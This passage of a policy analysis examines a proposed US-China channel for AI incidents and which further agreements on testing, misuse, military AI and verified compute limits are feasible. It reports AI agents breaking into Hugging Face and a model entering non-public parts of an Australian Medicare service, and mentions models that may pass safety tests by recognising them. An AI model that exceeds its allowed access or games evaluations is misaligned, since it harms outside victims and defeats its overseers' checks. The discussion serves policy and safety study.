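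Experts disagree about whether better incident reporting at home should come before the channel. Paul Triolo, the consultant quoted by VOA, thinks it should. Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, written after the May summit, would start the channel at once because waiting for mature systems might take too long. The hospital example suggests that the channel could handle questions right away, as Karson and Koh propose, but that warnings would first require better reporting at home, as Triolo argues. Washington could answer a question from Beijing by telephoning half a dozen companies that want to help. But to warn Beijing about an accident the Chinese have not noticed, it would need a company to come forward on its own.

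### Would the incidents of 2026 have met the threshold?

OpenAI's agents broke into two outside systems in the summer of 2026. The better-known target was the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI dates that attack to 11–13 July in its technical report. Arnold and Llerena (2026) report in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and that OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its agents were responsible. They use the case to argue for better rules on sharing information.

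For five days the public knew that an autonomous agent had carried out a serious attack, but not whose agent it was. OpenAI itself did not work that out until 20 July. If the victim had been a Chinese platform, even an honest and well-organised American government would have had little to tell Beijing before then. Developers would need to be able to search their agents' records for an outside address within minutes, and nobody has made that a condition of the channel.

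In the second case, in June, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service during internal training and evaluation. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. According to VOA, Australia made its public statement about the breach after the Hugging Face affair, so the public learned of the breach weeks later at the earliest.

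Whether such cases should set off an alert depends on the threshold, and experts have proposed very different ones:

- Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country.
- Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital.
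- Karson and Koh define an incident as a distinct event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response. They exclude slow problems, such as a model that gradually gets worse.
- *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* would escalate at once, before anyone has confirmed harm, if a developer loses control of a model, if someone steals its files or if it helps with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

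The table shows how these thresholds apply to both incidents and to the invented one, assuming that each victim was in China.

| Threshold | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Invented hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access (Triolo) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Serious physical or economic harm (Chan) | Probably not | No | Yes |
| Danger needing an urgent, large-scale response (Karson and Koh) | Arguable | No | Probably |
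| Loss of developer control | Yes | Probably | Yes |

A threshold based on harm would have missed the Medicare case and probably the Hugging Face one, the incidents that got both governments interested in a channel. A threshold based on access would have caught both, but it would also catch an agent that guessed the password to a small business's website. If agents become as common as their makers hope, duty officers could receive hundreds of such alerts a week and stop reading them carefully.

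The channel would work better with two thresholds than with one. Engineers could review cases of unauthorised access that did little damage at a monthly meeting, and officials could reserve urgent messages for serious harm or an agent that nobody has managed to stop. Melanie Sisson of Brookings suggests a third level. She told VOA that communication should quickly reach the leaders if an incident affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

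Both companies in the Hugging Face case were American, so Washington might have seen no reason to tell Beijing. But Chinese developers distribute their models through the platform and would have wanted to know whether anyone had tampered with them. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, adds that an openly available model from the Chinese company Z.ai reportedly helped contain the agents.

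### Why some crisis lines get answered

When the governments announced the channel, ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compared it to a nuclear hotline. The original hotline grew out of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when American officials needed about 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Moscow. Washington and Moscow opened a direct link the next year. It carried typed text because leaders speaking through interpreters might misunderstand each other. Operators tested it every hour, and the Americans used passages from literature as test messages.

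In June 1967, Israeli forces mistakenly attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, during their war with Egypt. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading into the area were only going to help the ship. An AI channel would have to serve a very similar purpose, allowing one government to explain an alarming event before the other reacted to it.

The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 worked at a lower level. American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other and sometimes collided. The agreement set common signals and rules for captains, and required the navies to exchange information about incidents through their attachés and meet every year to go over complaints. The navies kept meeting through the early 1980s, when relations were otherwise terrible. The officers knew the subject and both navies wanted to avoid accidents, so politicians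 had little to exploit.

American calls to Beijing have a worse record. Karson and Koh write that calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered after the Belgrade embassy bombing in 1999 and the aircraft collision near Hainan in 2001. In February 2023, after the US Air Force shot down the Chinese balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who refused. The defence ministries have had their own telephone link since 2008, but a call requires 48 hours' notice.

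Chinese officials do sometimes answer calls. In October 2020 General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, because intelligence suggested that Beijing feared an American attack. Li took the call, and Milley told him that no attack was coming.

Whether Beijing answers depends partly on what the caller wants. Milley was offering reassurance that Beijing badly wanted, while the calls of 1999, 2001 and 2023 came when Beijing was angry and could show it by not picking up. Chinese officers also cannot easily speak before the Party leadership has decided its position, which is hard to do within hours of a collision. The Moscow link avoided this problem because a printed message arrives whether or not anyone is ready to talk.

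That is a bad sign for an AI hotline. In the Chengdu case Beijing would be the injured party, as in 1999, and might refuse to speak to Washington when it most needed information. The Americans should still be able to send the list of hidden accounts, because the hospital's technicians would use it even if angry officials in Beijing did not welcome it.

The channel would also need practice between emergencies. Karson and Koh want it kept in routine use, limited to technical facts and housed in civilian agencies, which they think would be less exposed to political disputes than the armed forces. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body that would agree on definitions, share information regularly, set notification procedures and review incidents. Their model is the maritime safety agreement that the American and Chinese militaries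 signed in 1998. That agreement is a modest precedent, since it did not prevent the Hainan collision and Beijing suspended its meetings after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022. But the meetings resumed in 2024, and few US-China arrangements from the 1990s have lasted as long.

Even a working channel cannot stop a government from doing something on purpose. In 2013 Washington and Moscow agreed to also use their nuclear notification centres for cyber incidents. Barack Obama's officials used the link in October 2016 to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election, and reportedly received a noncommittal answer.

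### Who would pick up

Bessent and He Lifeng negotiated the channel, but a treasury secretary is a poor choice to answer urgent calls outside working hours. Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department, which already runs the American end of the nuclear notification system, staff the channel with engineers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the model-testing centre in the Commerce Department. CAISI has testing agreements with the main American developers, so its staff know whom to call. On the Chinese side, they suggest the Foreign Ministry with the Cyberspace Administration, or the Cyberspace Administration in the lead, since it has technical staff and access to senior leaders.

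Xiao, of Tsinghua University, would start more modestly, with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. She worries about an "expertise-authority gap", because companies and universities know the most about frontier AI while only governments can manage a national crisis. Contacts could be named quickly and start work before anyone had agreed on a definition. But they would not help much if the contact in Beijing had to ask five ministries before replying. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that the leaders' endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process" unless there are agencies able to set thresholds and authorise follow-through.

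The choice of host would also affect how likely the line is to survive a trade dispute. A duty officer at the State Department can't bargain over tariffs, so Beijing would gain little by ignoring her. Karson and Koh report a concern in Washington that China will demand concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier arrangements. They think the best protection is for both governments to feel roughly equally threatened, and they see signs of this. China's 2025 national emergency plan, for example, lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

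### What an alert gives away

The main objection to the channel is that every alert reveals a weakness. When Washington tells Beijing about a runaway AI agent, it also reveals that a particular company has poor controls and a model capable of breaking into a hospital's network. When Beijing asks for help, it reveals which hospital was easy to hack and how quickly its technicians noticed.

How serious this is depends on what the other government already knows. In Chengdu, Beijing already knew the hospital was damaged, so an American explanation would reveal relatively little. An alert about an accident the other government has not noticed might prevent more damage, but it would also reveal much more, so a cautious government would be most tempted to withhold it.

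The two governments could reduce the risk by agreeing on a short form. It would cover times, addresses, effects and whether the software had stopped, but not how the model worked or how anyone had detected it. Chan thinks cooperation might start with limited technical exchanges of this kind, though he warns that distrust could hinder this. Both governments would also have to promise not to publish alerts. If Beijing read out Washington's first alert at a press conference, Washington would probably never send another. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful even in tense periods, but that its survival depends on how well both governments protect sensitive information.

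A government could also abuse the channel by attacking a network and then blaming a runaway agent. According to The Straits Times, the researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The list of hidden accounts would help the first time, but a country that had already reported three such accidents in a year, all in sensitive networks, should not expect to be believed again.

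Officials could settle much of this without another summit. They could exchange two contacts, agree on a one-page form and send a test message every week. Each government could then share unimportant details of a minor break-in to see whether the other kept them private, since a leak would do little harm. Getting companies to report on time will take much longer, and in the United States it will probably require a law.

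## Which further AI agreements are within reach?

Washington and Beijing have four obvious candidates for their next AI agreement. The easiest is probably an exchange of methods for testing models before release, followed by cooperation against criminals and terrorists who misuse AI. A properly defined rule on human control of military AI would be harder, and a limit on the pace or scale of frontier development would be hardest by far. This order depends more on how much each government would have to reveal, and whether it could catch the other cheating, than on how much they want each agreement.

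| Agreement, easiest first | Shared interest | What each government reveals | How a breach would show | Expertise needed | Who can remove the main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of testing methods | Knowing what a model can do before the public gets it | Test designs and some results | Bad methods fail when the other side tries them; withheld ones stay hidden | AI test engineers | Mostly the leaders, by letting engineers meet |
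| Cooperation against criminals and terrorists | Keeping attack tools from groups that threaten both | Facts about suspects, stolen models and weak safeguards | Ignored requests are obvious; quiet protection of hackers is not | Police, cyber and biosecurity specialists | Leaders in part: they can order help but not trust |
| Defined rule for military AI | Avoiding a war that a machine starts | Some doctrine, perhaps records of decisions | Rarely, and mostly after an attack | Officers, military lawyers, weapons engineers | Leaders for a text, technical work for any checking |
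| Limits on frontier development | Avoiding systems that nobody can control | Where the chips are and what they are doing | Monitoring and inspection, which are not ready | Chip-security engineers and inspectors | Leaders and engineers, and neither alone |

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, doubts that there is much room for further agreements. He thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship can support, VOA reported. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates cooperation. McGuire does see value in talks that help each government understand the risks. Comparing test methods is close to that kind of talk, so it is the one candidate that could succeed even if he is right.

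### Testing models before release

Engineers in both countries need to know whether a model passed a safety test because it is safe or because it recognised the test. In October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested this problem as a subject for technical exchanges, according to China Daily. He thought such exchanges could improve safety without binding either government to restrain its own developers. That should suit Trump, who dislikes restraining American companies.

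Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for subjects on which the two countries already think alike. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, technical standards, company white papers and the reports that developers publish with new models. Researchers read them line by line in the original languages and picked out 430 passages, labelling each by the risk or kind of governance it discussed. Two authors then separately judged how far the countries agreed on each subject, and settled their differences by discussion.

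They found strong overlap on the risks of unreliable systems and of systems that give users too little information about how they work. The countries also agreed strongly on using AI to improve safety and on consulting companies, academics and others. Overlap was only moderate on dangerous capabilities (such as help with making weapons), cybersecurity, model testing and outside audits. It was weak on privacy, legal liability and the disclosure of information. So the two countries agreed more about ordinary product safety than about the dangers that led their presidents to take up AI.

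The study is also dated, because 161 of its 189 American passages came from the executive branch, many of them from Joe Biden's order on AI, which Trump has revoked. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge this and add that areas of common ground aren't necessarily where dialogue would be most valuable.

The most useful finding for negotiators is that both countries wanted testing but tested for different things. Chinese tests concentrated on forbidden content. A benchmark from a Chinese state think tank put hazardous chemicals in the same category as gambling and pornography. The Biden order focused on how much a model would help someone build a weapon, compared with what they could already find online. A model that recited a textbook page about chlorine might fail a Chinese test but pass an American one, while a model that helped an amateur fix a failed experiment without naming anything forbidden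 might do the reverse.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers whether joint work would make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival in particular, expose other national secrets or create an opening for sabotage. It concludes that research on verification and the writing of common protocols pose fewer problems than sharing infrastructure or test methods. Siddiqui worked on both papers, so they are not entirely independent.

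Their reasons for seeing danger in an exchange on testing also show how to design one. Testers try to draw the best performance out of a model, and the techniques they use can make the model more useful. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. A good test for a dangerous skill also gives anyone trying to build that skill a score to aim for. Bucknall and colleagues see less danger in research on whether tests are reliable, shared software for running them, and ways to check the systems that monitor and contain AI agents.

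A cautious first exercise could use a model that anyone can download. An American and a Chinese team would run the same harmless tests on it and compare results. If their scores differed, they would learn about each other's methods by working out why, without seeing a secret model. National AI safety institutes from several countries have already run a pilot exercise using software that two of them developed.

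Politicians are the main obstacle. Bessent expects an exchange of this kind, and he and He Lifeng could arrange it without another summit, but some members of Congress will object to teaching a rival anything. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that the best Chinese models trailed American ones by about 3% on benchmark scores, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to China Daily. The narrower gap means Chinese engineers have more to offer in return than they used to, but it will also make Washington more nervous about helping them.

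Exchanging methods would not require any company to use them. Abiri wants the governments to discuss developers' duties next, but sees an American idea that is already policy as an obstacle. Such a duty would need legislation in Washington, so negotiating it would come later and be harder.

### Criminals and terrorists

Neither government wants criminals or terrorists to have an AI system that can attack a power grid or help make a virus. Xi told Trump in September that their countries should jointly prevent the misuse of AI, China Daily reported. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes earlier statements by the two governments and by groups of scientists from both countries that named misuse as a shared danger. Rivals have cooperated against criminals before. Bucknall and colleagues mention Chinese and American agreements to fight money laundering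 through cryptocurrency.

Siddiqui and colleagues suggest a working group on keeping advanced AI away from non-state actors. It would start with preventing the theft of model weights, the numerical settings that make up a trained model. Chinese developers were writing about model theft by 2021, and American companies have promised the White House that they will guard against it. The two governments could agree on minimum security standards without describing their own defences, as countries have long worked together on encryption standards.

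Such standards would do nothing about models that anyone can download. Several leading Chinese developers release their models this way, and a skilled user can strip out the safeguards. Bessent has complained about attacks carried out with Chinese models. If Washington asked Beijing to restrict free downloads in the name of fighting crime, Chinese officials would suspect it of trying to hold back their most successful exports.

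The governments also disagree about who the criminals are. In 2020 Washington took a Uyghur group, the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, off one of its terrorism lists, over Beijing's objections. A Chinese request for a suspected terrorist's conversations with an American chatbot might concern a dissident, and an American request about a hacker might concern someone who also works for China's Ministry of State Security. It would be better to agree on a list of acts, such as attacking a hospital or trying to make a pathogen, than on a list of groups.

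Even an agreement about acts would be hard to enforce, because a government that protected a useful hacker could say it had failed to find him. Biology is a better starting point. Both countries could require companies that make DNA to order to check their customers and screen for dangerous sequences. An inspector could then place a suspicious order and see whether the company filled it.

Xi and Trump can order their police to answer each other's requests, which would help somewhat, but they can't make either country's investigators believe that the other government has no hand in the crime. It is also unclear how highly Chinese regulators rank the biological danger. A Chinese safety standard mentioned the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons in early 2024, but a later draft left it out.

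### Keeping a human in military decisions

As TechRadar pointed out, Bessent did not specify in his account of the Shenzhen understanding which operations count as major or how much human participation is enough. Two hypothetical cases show why these details matter.

Suppose a colonel reads a plan to destroy the air defences along a stretch of coast, signs it at 5 a.m. and launches 200 drones. Over the next six hours, their software finds 120 targets and attacks them all without further human approval. The colonel has kept to the narrowest version of the rule, because a human was involved in launching the operation. But if the software mistakes a fire engine for a missile launcher at 9 a.m., no human will have checked the target before the drone strikes.

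If the rule required someone to approve each strike, the colonel would have an average of three minutes for each of 120 targets over six hours. But most targets would appear early, when the defenders switched on their radars. If 80 appeared in the first 20 minutes, she would have 15 seconds for each. Even with three colleagues sharing the work, each person would have only a minute per target, and they would probably accept almost everything the software proposed. The enemy could also jam the link to the drones, and an army that obeyed the rule would then have to stop its attack.

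Approving every strike might add little in practice, although it sounds much stricter. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) argues that control is meaningful only if it is effective and leaves somebody responsible for the result. By that standard, the colonel's single approval could give more meaningful control than 80 hurried ones if she had set tight limits in advance.

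A usable rule might therefore require a named officer to approve the area, period and kinds of target, and require new approval for anything outside them. It would need an exception for shooting down incoming missiles, which warships have done automatically for decades. It would also have to specify whether cyberattacks count as strikes.

Each military would have to explain something about how it gives orders, and could still cheat with little risk. The wreckage of a drone may show that it carried a radio link, but not whether anyone was using it. Armies could keep records of each approval to show after an accident, but they would be very unlikely to hand them over during a war. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for countries to check each other's compliance instead of relying on promises. It proposes limits on the computing used for military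 AI, on the unproven assumption that more computing makes such AI more dangerous. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that small systems may often be enough for narrow military uses. A limit on computing could therefore fail to cover the drones at all, though it might work for large systems that plan campaigns.

In Miami, the leaders could publish a vague sentence on human control sooner than their engineers could organise a joint test. A precise rule would be harder to agree on because it would have to specify what an officer may leave to the software. Liao thinks experts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. American and Chinese officers could work through invented scenarios together without revealing much about their real weapons, and this would give them specific cases to base rules on.

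### Who wants to slow down?

On 30 November Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run the rival companies OpenAI and Anthropic, published essays urging more caution in AI development. In September Amodei had called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation, and Altman had agreed that the development of the most advanced AI needed pacing. Much of the worry is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help design and train better AI systems and the process speeds up until people can no longer control it.

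A few days later, Chinese experts at the Hong Kong forum rejected the call. Gong Ke said that scientific evidence and market conditions should set the pace, not appeals from powerful people with their own interests, DonanımHaber reported. He has a point, because a general slowdown would help the leading companies stay ahead. But it would also cost them a great deal, and their interest in the outcome doesn't make their warning false.

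The same experts took the danger seriously. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the discussion, said that recursive self-improvement had already begun, but he preferred strengthening continuous monitoring of model behavior to slowing development. Even Gao Wen would restrict systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong's model is civil aviation, where regulators not only use standards and incident reports but can also ground aircraft.

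Opinion in Washington is more divided than it was in Hong Kong. VOA reported that Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and says this cannot wait until 2027. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a system a thousand times more capable than they are. Trump, who opposes global rules and anything that would stifle the technology, could veto a pause passed by Congress. A pause would also bind only American developers, and its opponents would ask what China was doing.

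The two governments will not agree to a general slowdown while Trump refuses one and China's advisers see no need for it. A conditional limit is less far-fetched. Gao's exception for systems that could change their own goals is similar to Amodei's worry, and 玉渊谭天 suggested that the two governments discuss what counts as a serious loss of control. They could agree that a developer must stop work on a system that fails certain tests until it has fixed the problem. Trump might accept that more easily than a cap on computing, because it would not affect most companies. But the governments would have to agree on the tests first, which is another reason to begin by exchanging methods.

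### Could anyone check a limit?

Baker and colleagues have written the most detailed account of how governments could check compliance with rules on frontier AI. Their working paper, which had not yet been formally peer reviewed, draws on existing research and 18 interviews with experts. It covers only large projects, defined as those that use thousands of advanced chips for several months.

Companies would first declare their large groups of chips and what they had run on them. Inspectors would then have to establish that the chips did the declared work, that the rules allowed it, that the known data centres did nothing else, and that nobody had hidden other data centres. Special hardware would let inspectors test a model without copying it. Both governments could examine the testing program in advance, and the program would release only a short answer, such as pass or fail.

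Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to do this, which they call layers. Each could in principle cover all four tasks.

| Layer | How it would work | How ready it is | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep signed records of what they run | Limited versions exist | Researchers have often broken such features, and better ones could mean replacing millions of chips |
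| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data passing between chips, to compare with the declared work | The strongest version needs redesigned hardware | Taps further from the chips see less |
| Power meters and other sensors | Meters estimate how much work the chips did, and trusted chips repeat parts of it | Needs new methods and equipment | A small secret project could hide in the margin of error |
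| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations privately and meet inspectors regularly | Could start fairly soon | Insiders may be too loyal or too frightened |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Could start fairly soon | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies look for secret projects | Governments already do this | Other countries may not believe the findings |

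A violator will exploit whichever of the four tasks inspectors do worst. Suppose inspectors catch 90% of false declarations and 80% of secret projects in known data centres, but find only 30% of hidden data centres. A government that wanted to cheat would build a hidden one, so the system would be only about 30% effective. Three methods that each found 30% of hidden sites would together find about 66% if their failures were unrelated. But the failures might be related, because a security service that can frighten whistleblowers can also tell employees what to say in interviews.

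The methods that governments could use soonest to detect secret AI projects depend on insiders talking. Public lists of contributors name 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, so a large project would be hard to keep secret. But as AI takes over more of the engineering, fewer people will know about such projects. China would also have to change its law or make a firm exception, because an engineer in Hangzhou who told an American inspector about a secret training run could go to prison.

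The more technical layers would rely less on people's courage, but Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around them until researchers make substantial progress. Replacing 4 million advanced chips with more secure ones could cost about $120 billion. The paper lists $4.1 million in 2024 grants for special hardware that checks what chips do, one of the leading approaches.

Negotiators have many proposals for verifying an AI agreement, but they lack equipment that has survived a determined attempt to fool it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data going in and out of a group of AI chips, even if the two countries share no processor that both trust. This would help to establish what known data centres did, but the paper deliberately leaves out hidden ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026)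 concludes that controls built into hardware are feasible in principle but "unevenly mature in practice". *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight detailed proposals for international agreements, one of which lists up to a hundred measures.

Limits on computing would also become less effective as chips get faster and training methods more efficient. A project that needs a vast data centre this year may later fit in a much smaller one. Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed limit could hold indefinitely, and see inspection mainly as a way to gain time to prepare defences. Governments could also try to restrict the research that makes training more efficient, though monitoring what scientists study would be far more intrusive than counting chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how to check such restrictions, but warns that this work could also teach people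 how to evade them.

Inspectors could not decide what happens after they find a violation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would put the United States and China on an executive council and support each country's efforts to check on the other. That is realistic about who has the power, but these two members would be the most likely to accuse each other of violations, and no higher authority could settle the dispute.

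If verification let Washington see how Chinese companies used American chips, Washington might allow more sales instead of banning whole classes of chip. But Beijing would have to accept American monitoring inside Chinese data centres while it is trying to end its dependence on American chips.

### What would change the order

The exchange on testing would no longer rank first if Congress barred American agencies from taking part, or if either delegation used the meetings mainly to learn how to make its own models stronger. Cooperation against criminals would look more promising after one success, such as Beijing arresting a hacker whom Washington had named, or an American company stopping an attack by acting on a Chinese warning.

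The military rule would move up to second place if Beijing published its own version of the Shenzhen understanding that specified which decisions need a human. A version that only repeated Xi's general call for human control should not change the ranking.

A disaster could quickly make the US and China more willing to limit AI development. Baker and colleagues point to the cooperation that followed the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Frightened leaders could sign a limit in a week, but the equipment to check compliance would take far longer to develop and install. Until it was ready, they would have to rely on informants and spies, and each side would have strong reasons to suspect the other of continuing development in secret.

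The governments can reduce that risk now by working together on verification, which Bucknall and colleagues consider one of the safest areas of research for rivals to share. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's nuclear test sites, which helped their governments agree on how to check a treaty limiting such tests. American and Chinese engineers could build a small cluster of chips, fit it with monitoring equipment and spend six months trying to run a forbidden program on it without being caught. If they succeeded, they would know which weaknesses to fix. If good teams from both countries kept failing, the best technical argument against limits would be much weaker, and the remaining obstacle would be whether the two presidents wanted an agreement.
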